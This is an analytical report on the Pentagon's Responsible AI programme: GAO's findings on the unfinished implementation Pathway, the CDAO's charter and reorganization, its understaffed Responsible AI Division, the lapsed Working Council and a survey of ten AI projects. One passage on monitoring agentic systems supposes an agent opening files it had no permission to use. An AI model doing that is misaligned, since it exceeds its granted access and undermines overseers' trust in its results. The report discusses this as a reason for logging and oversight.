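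Completing the Pathway would not prove that DOD's AI was safer. Most of the lines produce guidance, tools, plans, training or meetings. These could well make systems safer, but only if project teams use them, and a voluntary toolkit can be completed without changing any project. Lines 2.2.1 and 2.2.2 apply most directly to the systems themselves. Under these lines, component leads must require that AI developers supply training and manuals before fielding, and that operators get clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The measures of progress in line 1.1.3 cover the adoption of Responsible AI, including progress on the lines themselves, but a better test of safety would be how often fielded systems fail and how quickly someone notices.

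The 29 unfinished actions are still bad news for the department. DOD chose the actions itself, and many would provide things project teams need early on, such as test methods and contract language. A team that started in 2024 had to work without whatever wasn't ready, and may have signed contracts that are expensive to change.

DOD may never finish some of the 29 remaining lines. GAO made two recommendations, and neither is to complete them. Under the January 2026 strategy, the CDAO must also align existing AI policy with new priorities, which could lead it to rewrite or drop some of the lines. Dropping a few of them would matter little. Line 5.2.4, for example, is a public-affairs strategy with blog posts and op-eds. Dropping line 2.2.3 would be more serious, because program offices would lack the guidance that makes them responsible for monitoring AI after it is fielded.

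## The oversight office and its unfilled posts

The CDAO has to carry out its share of the Pathway while most posts in its Responsible AI Division are empty. Over the past few years, the CDAO has also waited a long time for a charter, changed leaders frequently and moved down the hierarchy.

### From the Joint AI Center to the CDAO

A memo of 27 June 2018 created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office, and placed it under the department's chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center's job under the memo was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and to carry out large efforts of its own, on problems such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

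In December 2021 Hicks ordered the JAIC to merge with the office of the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and Advana, which ran a large platform for analyzing the department's data. The merged office, the CDAO, began operating on 1 February 2022. Its head reported directly to Hicks, who later said she had wanted an "empowered" officer.

The merger gave the new office a broad job. Its charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), lists 41 responsibilities, from cataloging the department's data to helping with foreign military sales. Only two mention responsible AI. One covers work with other countries, and the other puts the officer in charge of strategy, guidance and policy on AI assurance (roughly, evidence that a system works as it should), including how DOD applies the ethical principles.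 Responsible AI therefore competes with a lot of other work for staff and attention.

### A charter two years late

For most of its existence, the CDAO had no charter. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* called for one by 1 June 2022. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) reports that two years after that date, the charter and the instruction meant to put it into effect were still drafts. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in November 2024 that the CDAO's role was unclear to the people who had to work with it.

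A 2022 memo made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the chief information officer was already responsible for information systems. The inspector general's evaluation found that the two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" meant, especially for cloud computing systems that include AI, and that both worried their responsibilities overlapped. It also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations Hicks had merged. The draft charter and instruction would have absorbed or canceled only six of them.

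Officials blamed the delay on the coordination a charter needs across the department, and on a shortage of staff in the administrative office that helps publish such documents. The CDAO objected to other parts of the evaluation, arguing that it already had working guidance for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy and that any uneven use of AI came from DOD's "siloed structure". The inspector general declined to adopt the siloed-structure explanation because the evaluation had gathered no evidence for it. The explanation is plausible for an organization like DOD, but it also supports having a charter, since offices that work separately have more need of a document that sets out who decides what.

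The CDAO submitted its finished guidance for the 2023 strategy before the evaluation came out, and the inspector general closed that recommendation. The charter took effect on 18 November 2024, four days after the evaluation. Maher (2024), in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy*, described it as long awaited. David Edwards of the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the charter went "a long way" toward explaining the CDAO's role. But the instruction was still a draft under administrative review, which could take months. In describing responsibilities as of January 2026, GAO cites the charter, the Pathway and the 2023 strategy, but not the instruction. The instruction may still not have been issued, or it may just have added little on Responsible AI.

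The charter let the CDAO set policy for the whole department through instructions, after coordinating with the affected offices, and obtain reports from components. The CDAO could therefore have proposed turning the 2021 memo on the tenets into a formal instruction, though this would have taken time and the services might have resisted.

### The move to the research office

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* describes his memo, which the outlet obtained. Feinberg wanted one official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, and closer ties between researchers and the forces that use their work. He also wanted a decision on who would run and pay for large platforms such as Advana and Maven. He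 asked for monthly progress reports and wrote that all actions had to "accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI. The CDAO (2025) also presented the move as a way to speed up the department's adoption of AI.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the new arrangement in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said that the office could work faster because it no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering AI to the people who need it. He argued that the move had made AI "more prominent", though he knew that some analysts thought it would bury AI in the bureaucracy. Michael had cut the department's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it, which gives Mapes's argument some support. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the change would not add layers of review.

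Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the JAIC, took the opposite view. He said that when the Pentagon moves an office that had reported to the deputy secretary or secretary, the force hears "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" and cites analysts who expected new bureaucratic barriers. It also points to the precedent of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary, and it could do the same for the CDAO.

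Mapes may well be right about delivery. By the CDAO's own count, GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI tools, has reached a million users. It is hard to tell how much the new reporting line contributed, since the platform was a high priority anyway. But fast delivery is weak evidence about oversight, where rank probably matters more. The CDAO can't order the Army to hire testers or record its risks, so it has to persuade the Army or, if that fails, get someone senior to step in. Before August 2025 it could take the problem straight to the deputy secretary. Now it has to convince Michael first, and he may have other disputes to settle with the same people.

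The move could also help with some Responsible AI work. The research under secretary already shares several tasks with the CDAO, including the testable requirements that Directive 3000.09 calls for. These tasks may go faster when both offices have the same boss. But that boss also has to deliver AI quickly, and he may settle conflicts between speed and caution before they reach the deputy secretary.

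Feinberg's memo also outdated a basic provision of the new charter within nine months of its issue, because the charter states that the CDAO reports directly to the secretary. The memo gave the research office 120 days, until 12 December 2025, to recommend changes. A revision could leave the power to issue instructions with the CDAO or transfer it to Michael. If it were transferred, any formal instruction on Responsible AI would need his signature.

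The office has also had trouble keeping its leaders. At least four people have held the top job since 2022, not counting acting heads: Craig Martell, Radha Plumb, Douglas Matty and Cameron Stanley. Matty left in December 2025 to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, and Mapes filled in. DefenseScoop (2025) reported then that DOD had changed its vision and priorities for the office several times. Earlier that year, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* described the departure of many senior leaders and technical employees. According to fiscal year 2026 budget documents, which DefenseScoop also covered, the office's chief technology officer post "no longer exists". A small Responsible AI unit would have struggled to grow in these conditions, even under a supportive leader.

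### Three units with Responsible AI duties

GAO identifies three units within the CDAO that play significant roles in Responsible AI. One of them, the Responsible AI Division, specializes in it. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. It also had to streamline policies and regulations that stand in the way. These duties can conflict, because a test required to build trust may look like a barrier to a program manager with a deadline.

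The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy or revise existing policy, following guidance from the White House and other parts of the executive branch. It uses policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI use cases with existing DOD policy to find policy gaps, risks, and problems with safety or performance. The hypothetical Army software that finds vehicles in drone video would be a good candidate, since Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover the unarmed version and the agencies might find that gap before an accident exposed it.

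The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect and share lessons from across the department about Responsible AI tools and practices. Policy writers could then learn, for instance, that teams skip a step in the SHIELD assessment because it takes too long. The plan depends on components reporting what happened, including what went wrong, and on someone at the CDAO having time to read the reports.

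The work is split in a way that makes sense in principle, with one unit for assessment and testing, one for rules and one for experience. But much of what officials told GAO about the two branches concerns plans, so it isn't safe to assume that the branches were already making up for the division's empty posts.

### Three of ten posts

According to Bot Mutiny, a 2023 resourcing memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that three of the ten were filled as of February 2026, and that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after the move to the research office.

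An AI ethicist could help project teams apply the vaguer terms in the ethical principles, such as "appropriate" care. For example, the Army team might ask how many civilian vehicles its software can be allowed to mislabel. An ethicist could not settle that alone, but could help the team work out what harm the errors would do, who would suffer it and who should have the authority to accept it. Engineers can measure the error rate, but may not be trained to answer those questions.

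The ten posts are for Responsible AI alone. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) refers to the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI, which a reader could take to mean the whole CDAO. An organization chart from the CDAO (2025) shows separate branches for data platforms, analytics, acquisition and assurance, among others, so the CDAO has many other employees. Some of them, including people in the two branches GAO describes, presumably spend part of their time on Responsible AI.

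The figure also doesn't show whether the division shrank. It could have hired eight people and lost five, or never hired more than three. If people left, the CDAO needs to find out why before it replaces them. If it never filled the posts, the cause may be funding, slow recruitment or a lack of interest from its leaders. A lack of hiring authority is less likely, because the Department of Defense's charter directs the CDAO to use whatever special hiring authorities are available, including a personnel system for cyber specialists.

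Officials did not expect to hire, which is in some ways more worrying than the vacancies. New offices often take a while to fill their posts, but this one was three years past its resourcing memo. Restructuring could justify a few months' wait, since the jobs might soon disappear, but Feinberg had ordered the move six months before the February count. NPR confirmed with GAO that DOD had still not carried out the staffing recommendation by 22 October 2026, more than a year after the move.

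### The cut to the civilian workforce

The division's shortage came during a large reduction in DOD's civilian staff. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that the department lost about 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 through resignations, layoffs and a hiring freeze that led to nearly 60,000 fewer new hires than in recent years. The loss was about a tenth of the original workforce, which Military Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* puts at more than 793,000. Hegseth's memo of 28 February 2025 barred the department from filling any vacant civilian position during the freeze without his approval.

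CDAO officials told GAO that they had not hired for the division's vacant posts because of the restructuring. GAO has not attributed the vacancies to these cuts, and the cuts alone are unlikely to explain them, since a ten-person unit that lost staff at the department's average rate would still have nine people. The freeze is a more plausible cause than the cuts because it would have most affected units where many posts were already empty, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a particular appointment.

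The law requires the secretary to analyze how staff cuts would affect readiness, workload, lethality and several other matters before making them. In a separate 2026 review, GAO found that DOD had not consistently done this and had no plan to assess the lessons afterward. The Pentagon may therefore not know how the cuts affected small specialist units like this office. It also had no complete picture of its AI staff before the cuts, because it had not fully carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce.

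The Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is a closer comparison. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, starting in May 2025, and ended its contractor support within a week. That left it with 24 percent of its authorized posts, close to the 30 percent that were filled at the Responsible AI Division. However, Hegseth abolished the testing posts, whereas the division's unfilled posts still exist. The director of operational testing helps the CDAO produce the Pathway's testing toolkit, but after these cuts the CDAO can't rely on the testing office to make up for its own staff shortage.

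### How much work falls on the division

GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that three was "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility. With 378 known use cases, each of the three would have 126 projects to follow. Even a full staff of ten would have had about 38 each, too many for close attention. The division would not have inspected every project in any case, because DOD's federated arrangement leaves most of that work to the components. For an Army program, the first indication of whether it had proper tests is therefore how many testers the Army has.

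A fairer measure of the division's workload is the list of about 30 actions for which the Pathway names the CDAO first. If the division handled all of them, each of its three employees would have ten, compared with three each at full strength. The actual number is probably lower, since other parts of the CDAO do some of the work and some actions are complete. But even a few would be a lot for one person, because a testing toolkit or a set of standard contract clauses can take a small team many months, and someone has to keep it current afterward.

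A central office has to do some of these jobs. The Navy can't write AI policy for the Army. If each component invents its own measures of progress, nobody can compare the components' progress. If each service wrote its own contract clauses, a company could learn which service asks for the least access to its data and press the others to accept the same terms. A central office is also best placed to notice when the Marine Corps has solved a problem the Air Force is still working on, and to bring the components together in the Working Council. But a component can usually test a particular system, train its operators and monitor it in the field without the CDAO, provided it has the people and some guidance.

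According to NPR, officials who answered GAO's survey said that more access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who know them, would help them incorporate Responsible AI. Components could hire such people themselves, but they would be competing for the same specialists, and a small project might need one for only a few days a year. A central team that takes questions from everyone would be cheaper, but with three people it would have a long queue.

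Bot Mutiny reports a complaint, made in a Marine Corps response, that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Fixing this seems to be the CDAO's job, since it owns the toolkit and could seek approval once, for everybody, to put it on classified networks. The gap could be serious because software that picks out targets is more likely than office software to run on those networks, and it needs careful risk assessment more.

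An Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Adding staff at the CDAO would not fix this directly, because the government has to secure access in the contract. The Pathway's standard clauses would help, though a company with few rivals could still refuse them.

The survey closed six months before the staffing count, and it did not test whether the vacancies caused any of these problems. There is also little reason to treat ten as the right number. The memo that set it predates GenAI.mil, which made generative AI available to a million people, so the need may have grown. Whom the CDAO hires may matter as much as how many people it hires. If it can fill only two or three of the empty posts, hiring people to get the toolkit onto classified networks and finish the contract clauses would probably help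 more projects than hiring people to review projects one at a time.

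## The coordinating council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Division has only three people, so the components have more reason to learn from each other. Their forum for this is the Responsible AI Working Council, which went between seven and ten months without meeting in 2024 and 2025.

### Origin and membership

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had an earlier forum of this kind, the Responsible AI Subcommittee. Executive Gov (2020) reported that the center had set it up under DOD's AI working group to develop ethical and legal frameworks for acquiring and using AI. The subcommittee's members came from bodies such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-range military research.

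Hicks created the Working Council a year later, in the same May 2021 memo that set out the six tenets. She told 18 organizations to send a representative. These were the departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, six under secretaries' offices (acquisition, finance, intelligence, policy, personnel and research), the general counsel, the inspector general, the privacy office, the director of operational testing, the cost assessment office, the chief data officer and the chief information officer. The organizations had 14 days to name someone, and the center then had 30 days to train the people they chose.

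The representatives had to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank. People at this level usually know their organization's programs well enough to speak for it but rarely control enough money or staff to settle a dispute between two services. The memo doesn't name four of the ten components that GAO later surveyed: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The center could approve extra members, so some of the four may have joined later.

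The council is most useful for problems that one component can't solve alone. If the invented Army team sends its vehicle labels to an Air Force unit, for example, the two services need to agree on what 90 percent confidence means and who should be told about errors. Members can also discover problems they share. The Marine Corps is probably not the only service that needs Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and a joint request from several components would give the CDAO a better reason to provide them first.

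### From drafting the plan to carrying it out

Hicks's memo described the council as an "initial" working body. The council's main task was to write the Pathway, including a description of its own future role.

In the Pathway, the council gave itself a permanent role. The components' Responsible AI leads would report to the council on their progress and any barriers they needed help removing. The council would report to the CDAO's governing council, a body at the level of four-star generals and admirals, which could take a problem to the deputy secretary if necessary.

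According to FedScoop, the CDAO wanted to simplify by putting the more than 20 working groups and other forums it had inherited from the organizations that merged into it under one governing council, chaired by Craig Martell. His deputy, Margaret Palmieri, said the CDAO used the council to get feedback from across the department before taking business to the deputy secretary.

Suppose the Army's lead reports that nobody in the service can test AI on a classified network. At a Working Council meeting, the Navy's representative might offer a Navy laboratory, which would solve the problem. If nobody could help, the council could ask the four-star body for money to build a laboratory. When the Working Council doesn't meet, the Army lead can still report the barrier to the CDAO, as the Pathway requires, but may never hear about the Navy's laboratory.

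### The lapse and the reasons for it

The lapse ran from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed it on competing work, which EconoTimes identifies as the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

The toolkit can explain only the beginning of the lapse. The CDAO presumably released it before Plumb left in January 2025, since the announcement quotes her, and the council stayed inactive for about seven more months. The council had also helped create the first toolkit in 2023, so work on a second could have been a reason to meet.

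The risk-management effort may have lasted longer. It was likely a response to the framework that the Biden White House issued in October 2024, which required national security agencies to identify high-impact uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards. This would have taken the CDAO a lot of time. But the components run the projects, so the office would have needed their help to find the high-impact ones, and the council already brought many of the components together.

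A more sympathetic explanation is that the same few people had to run the council and do the office's other work. Someone has to set the agenda, collect papers and follow up on what members agree, and in a small unit that person may also be writing the toolkit. Skipping a meeting or two under this pressure is understandable, but a gap of more than half a year is harder to excuse, especially since the components were still supposed to be carrying out the Pathway.

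The new administration did not cause the lapse, which began before it took office on 20 January 2025. But most of the lapse occurred under the new administration, while the CDAO was losing senior leaders and the department was restricting civilian hiring. These problems may have prolonged the gap, although the officials who explained it to GAO cited competing projects. Leaders appointed by both administrations could have restarted the meetings sooner.

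GAO had begun its audit in September 2024, so the council stopped meeting while auditors were examining Responsible AI. The council resumed meeting in August 2025, the same month that GAO's survey closed and Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research office. The auditors' questions or the reorganization may have prompted the restart, but there is no public evidence for either. Officials answered the survey between June and mid-August, mostly or entirely during the lapse, so their answers may describe Responsible AI when coordination was at its weakest.

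### What the Joint Staff and the Air Force lacked

Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into Responsible AI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration." One of the four, the Joint Staff, was not among the ten components surveyed.

The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, probably including its memo on the requirements process. For that memo, it would first draft wording on what a requirement for an AI system should include. It would then need the services to check whether their program offices could follow the wording, the testers whether they could measure the results, and the CDAO whether it fits the ethical principles. Their comments are likely to conflict. For example, the testers might want every requirement to state a maximum error rate, while a service might object that nobody can know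 a realistic rate so early.

If the council were meeting, the Joint Staff could circulate one draft and have the testers and the services work out their disagreements in the same room. Now it has to find the right person in up to 17 other organizations, collect comments separately and relay each objection to the others, and every change may start another round. Pentagon offices coordinate documents this way all the time, but it is slower, and a disagreement can go unanswered for weeks.

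Air Force officials were building their own governance structure for AI and had difficulty getting practices from other components. A service that sets up an oversight body has to decide who sits on it, which projects it reviews and when, what evidence project teams must provide, and whether it can stop a project or only advise. Other components had probably faced the same choices, since nine of the ten in the survey had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so.

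At a council meeting, the Air Force representative could have asked who already had such a body, what its rules were and what its members would change. Members' suggested changes are the hardest to learn about elsewhere, because official guidance rarely records that a review came too late to matter or that project teams found the forms useless. Without the council, the Air Force had to work out whom to ask, and those people had no particular duty to answer. It could copy a weak arrangement or spend months on one that another service had already tried.

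The Pathway provides for a written alternative. Line 1.2.2 requires the CDAO to maintain a central repository of exemplary AI uses, with best practices and ways of reducing risk. A good repository would have helped the Air Force somewhat. But it would depend on the components' reports, and because it is meant for examples of AI use, it might contain little about how to run an oversight body.

These accounts are decent evidence that the lapse made work harder, since they come from officials who were trying to do that work. They are much weaker evidence of lasting damage, because almost any official would agree that collaboration would have helped with a problem, and nobody can tell how much faster the Joint Staff or the Air Force would have finished if the council had met. The accounts also don't show that the lapse made any AI system less safe.

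### What a charter would fix

The council started meeting again without a charter. GAO concluded that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" without one, and recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency.

Roles cover who chairs the council, who belongs to it and who takes over when the chair leaves. Succession matters in an office that has had at least four heads since 2022. The 2021 memo is now of little help because it puts the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in charge of the council and gives the chief data officer a seat, and both offices have since become part of the CDAO. Responsibilities cover what the council must produce and which questions it can decide. A charter could, for instance, require it to keep a list of unresolved barriers and send that list to the governing council.

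Of these, meeting frequency addresses the lapse most directly, because a meeting can be overdue only if a rule sets when it must happen. If the council had been required to meet every quarter, someone could have pointed to a missed meeting by about March 2025.

GAO has a general standard for bodies like this one. Its guide to collaboration between agencies, which it revised in 2023, lists eight leading practices:

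- Define common outcomes.
- Ensure accountability.
- Bridge organizational cultures.
- Identify and sustain leadership.
- Clarify roles and responsibilities.
- Include relevant participants.
- Leverage resources and information.
- Develop and update written guidance and agreements.

The council does reasonably well on some of these. The Pathway gives its members common outcomes, and the 2021 memo includes most of the relevant offices. It does worse on leadership, because the meetings stopped when the CDAO got busy, and on accountability, because nobody seems to have had to explain the gap. It also fails to put roles and responsibilities in writing, because it has no charter. GAO had already concluded in a 2022 review that DOD collaborated on AI but could follow leading practices more fully. Bot Mutiny reports that an earlier GAO recommendation on AI collaboration was still open in May 2026.

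DOD had also asked for the charter in the Pathway, which states that the Working Council should "formalize its role through a charter", with the CDAO's approval. The council wrote those words in 2022 and could have drafted the charter soon afterward, but it may have been waiting for the CDAO's own charter, which came out only in November 2024. By then the council had stopped meeting or was about to stop.

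The Pathway's instruction to write the council's charter appears in its description of roles, not in any of its 16 governance actions. The CDAO could therefore complete all 16 and still leave the council without a charter, which may be one reason the charter went unwritten for so long.

### Whether a charter would keep the council meeting

CDAO officials blamed the lapse on other work. A charter requiring quarterly meetings would not have given the office more time or helped it finish the toolkit sooner. DOD also has a poor record of meeting its own written deadlines in this area, including those for the Pathway and the CDAO's charter.

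The council's history also suggests that a charter isn't strictly necessary, since the council apparently worked when its leaders wanted it to. Without a charter, it produced the Pathway, helped create the first toolkit, and started meeting again in August 2025.

But a council that meets only when its leaders have time will tend to stop when they are busiest, which may be when components most need help. If 18 representatives met for two hours every quarter, they would spend a total of 144 hours a year in meetings, less than four weeks of one person's working time. The CDAO would probably do most of the preparation, which would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the time several components would spend separately designing the same oversight body.

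A charter could also make the council less dependent on the CDAO. It could let the Army's or Navy's Responsible AI lead call a meeting and chair it when the CDAO can't, and require the chair to explain any missed meeting to the governing council. A charter that only set a schedule would be weaker, because the CDAO could satisfy it with short quarterly calls at which nobody decided anything, and the representatives would soon start sending their deputies.

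GAO is right to ask for a charter, mainly because writing one takes little effort, but the staffing shortage is the harder problem. If the charter leaves all the organizing to a three-person division, the next large project could easily stop the meetings again.

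## How ten AI projects applied the guidelines

While the Working Council was not meeting, ten components answered GAO's questions about their own AI projects. Their answers are the part of GAO's review that deals most directly with AI systems, since the rest mostly concerns the offices and documents behind them.

### How GAO ran the survey

GAO surveyed the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, two combatant commands and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, asking each about one selected use case. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research office. According to EconoTimes, GAO kept its summaries of the cases current through March 2026. A summary may therefore be more recent than the survey answers about the system's monitoring, and a team with no monitoring plan in July 2025 could have written one by March 2026.

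GAO took one case from each component, which covered a wide range of organizations but did not represent DOD's AI projects proportionally. The Army probably has many more AI projects than the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, yet each contributes one of the ten answers. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO calls the survey nongeneralizable. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate. If GAO had randomly drawn ten of DOD's 378 known use cases and gotten a particular answer for four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share across the department would run from about 12 to 74 percent.

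It's also hard to guess which way the sample is biased. If the components helped choose their projects, they had a reason to offer well-run ones, and DOD's other projects could be worse. But a component might also have offered its most ambitious project, which could be the hardest to govern and the furthest from completion.

A survey like this can show that a problem exists more reliably than it can show how common the problem is. One answer from the Marine Corps is enough to establish that at least one project lacked a tool, whatever the other projects had. Officials were also describing their own components' work to an auditor, so their unflattering answers are more believable than their flattering ones.

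### Target recognition and agents

GAO names automatic target recognition and agentic AI among the ten cases. These technologies can fail in different ways, so the same survey question can require much more of one team than of another. GAO uses Maven to explain what a use case is, but Maven is not necessarily one of the ten.

Target recognition software typically searches an image for regions that might contain something of interest, compares each region with patterns it learned from labeled examples, and gives it a label and a score. Someone has to set the score above which the software reports a target. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. No setting avoids both errors, so the people running the program have to decide how many of each they can accept. If the requirements don't specify this, whoever tunes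 the software decides.

An agentic system receives a goal, chooses a step, carries it out (by searching a database, for example), reads the result and chooses the next step. Mistakes can accumulate over these steps. If each step were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all ten steps of a task would be right only about 60 percent of the time. Agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but testers have to run whole tasks to measure it.

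Monitoring differs too. An analyst can check a target label against later imagery, but checking an agent's final answer isn't enough, because the agent may have reached a correct answer by opening files it had no permission to use. Someone needs records of every step the agent took and time to read at least some of them.

A project's stage matters as much as its technology when judging its answers to GAO. GAO asked whether outputs would be monitored after deployment, which suggests that at least some of the systems were not yet in service. A team running an early experiment may reasonably have no formal requirements or monitoring plan, though it should have some idea of the risks. A team about to sign a production contract needs requirements, and one about to field a system needs to know who will monitor it.

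### The answers

EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny both report counts from the survey. In the table, the last column gives the tenet that each subject fits best.

| Subject | Answers for the ten cases | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 components had established, or taken steps to establish, these bodies in guidance | Governance |
| Oversight activities | 7 components had taken steps to establish these activities in guidance | Governance |
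| Requirements | 4 respondents said that no requirements for their case matched the tenets | Requirements validation |
| Operational risks | 6 said their offices had identified risks, 4 said they had not | Product and acquisition lifecycle |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know | Warfighter trust |

None of these counts concerns the ecosystem or workforce tenets, which a project team could hardly carry out alone anyway.

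#### Oversight

The components did best on governance. According to EconoTimes, GAO credited each of the ten with some action on governance for the project it reported on. But the 2021 memo makes governance the responsibility of the department and its components, so a component can make progress on it without changing anything about a project. Hicks had also told them to set up oversight structures four years before the survey, so "taken steps to establish" is a fairly generous standard.

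The count covers steps taken "in guidance", so a component that had written a document creating an AI review board is among the nine. A component that had only started to set up the board also counts. Bot Mutiny adds that components had done these things to varying degrees. Nine components had established a body or started to, and seven had taken steps in guidance toward oversight activities, so two or three had done the first but not the second. Such a board may have members and a chair but no schedule of reviews or list of projects to examine.

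#### Requirements

The four answers on requirements are the most worrying in the survey, because contractors build what the requirements describe. But there may be innocent explanations, such as a project being an experiment with no formal requirements to match to the tenets.

The wording could also have confused people. Suppose the invented Army team requires its software to find 90 percent of military vehicles in fog. This requirement serves the ethical principle that systems should be reliable. But an official who compared it with the six tenets, which mostly describe how to run a department, could reasonably answer that it matched none of them.

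The bad explanation is that the requirements cover things like range and processing speed but leave out error rates and how an operator switches the system off. Anyone with access to the four sets of requirements could read them to see which explanation is right. The other six projects may not have done much better, since a single matching requirement would have kept a project out of the four.

#### Monitoring

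Nobody told GAO that a system's outputs would go unmonitored, but three officials didn't know whether they would be monitored. Their projects may have been at an early stage, they may not have been in charge of fielding plans, or nobody may have thought about monitoring.

Even a young project has to plan for monitoring before deployment, because the team has to build in what monitoring requires. The Army's drone would need to store its footage and the software's labels, or have enough radio capacity to send them back. The contract would have to let the Army keep and use that data. GAO's own framework for responsible AI in federal agencies covers continuous monitoring along with design, development and deployment.

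Continuous monitoring also takes more labor than it may seem to. Suppose the vehicle software normally mislabels 2 percent of objects, and snow doubles that rate. An analyst who checks 100 labels a week would expect to find four errors instead of two. But four or more errors would turn up by chance in about one week out of seven even if the error rate hadn't changed, so the analyst couldn't conclude much from one bad week. With 1,000 labels, the expected number would rise from 20 to 40, a jump that would almost never happen by chance. A project could describe its monitoring as continuous with either number of weekly checks, but it would notice the problem quickly only with 1,000.

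#### Risks

The six offices that had identified operational risks were doing what the guidelines ask, and their projects are not necessarily more dangerous than the others. A team that has recorded that its software makes errors in smoke can test it in smoke, or tell operators not to trust it there. But an office could have identified several risks and reduced none of them.

The other four projects probably had risks to find. Almost any AI system will meet conditions in the field that its training data didn't cover, and an enemy has good reason to create more of them. Being at an early stage is also a weaker excuse for not identifying risks than for not monitoring, because a team can list what might go wrong before it has any software. But the respondents answered for their own offices, so a separate test organization may have identified risks they didn't know about.

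#### How the weak answers overlap

Officials gave eleven weak answers in total: four on requirements, four on risks and three on monitoring. The weak answers could have come from as few as four of the ten projects or from all ten.

If the problems were concentrated in four teams, those teams would need direct help. If nearly every project had one gap, the cause would more likely be a shortage of guidance, tools or staff across the department. GAO's recommendations fit the second case better because they concern the CDAO's council and workforce, not the ten projects, but the totals are consistent with either case.

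### What stood in the way

Some of the obstacles that components described would stop even a team that wanted to apply the guidelines. The clearest example came from the Marine Corps, which said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Classified work takes place on networks that DOD keeps separate from the public internet. A team whose sensor data is secret generally can't describe its system in an unclassified tool, because the description may be secret too. The team could leave out the sensitive parts, but those may carry most of the risk.

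This obstacle mainly blocks the lifecycle tenet, under which DOD develops the tools and guidance that projects use from start to finish. The questions in the SHIELD assessment and the DAGR risk guide look easy to move onto a classified network because they are mostly text. The roughly 70 technical tools that the toolkit links to would be much harder to move, since each would need security approval and many probably depend on other open-source packages. The CDAO could move the text first, so that classified teams could at least record their risks the same way other teams do.

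Classification also limits what the rest of the department can learn. If a secret project finds that a common type of camouflage defeats its software, the team can't record that in a repository open to people without clearances, so other projects may have to discover the same weakness themselves.

The opaque proprietary models in the Air Force response hinder testing, which is part of the warfighter trust tenet. The Air Force can still show such a model thousands of images and count its mistakes, and for many purposes that is the most important test. But if testers don't know what was in the training data, they can't rule out that the model was trained on some of their test images, and a model usually does better on images it has already seen.

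Testers also have to guess where to look for weaknesses. If a company disclosed that only 1 percent of its training footage showed snow, testers would know to start with snow. After an update, they may not be able to tell what the company changed, so they have to repeat the whole test or accept some risk that a part they skipped got worse. The ethical principle of traceability is even harder to meet, because it calls for auditable methods and data sources, which outside testing can't supply.

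Companies have an understandable reason to limit access to their data and methods, which are often what they are selling. The government therefore has to negotiate for access and probably pay for it. DOD could learn from its past contracts which terms secure enough access at a reasonable price. But in a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO reported that officials at DOD and three other agencies were not prepared to collect such lessons, because their policies didn't require it. GAO's examples of what the agencies could be missing included contract terms on data rights and testing. If an Air Force program negotiated good access to a model, the Navy might not learn which terms secured it.

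The third shortage is expertise. NPR reported that survey respondents wanted more access to people who know the guidelines. Lacking such people is a failure under the workforce tenet, but it would do the most harm when a project's staff write requirements and look for risks. An engineer who has never worked with confidence scores probably won't think to write a requirement for their accuracy.

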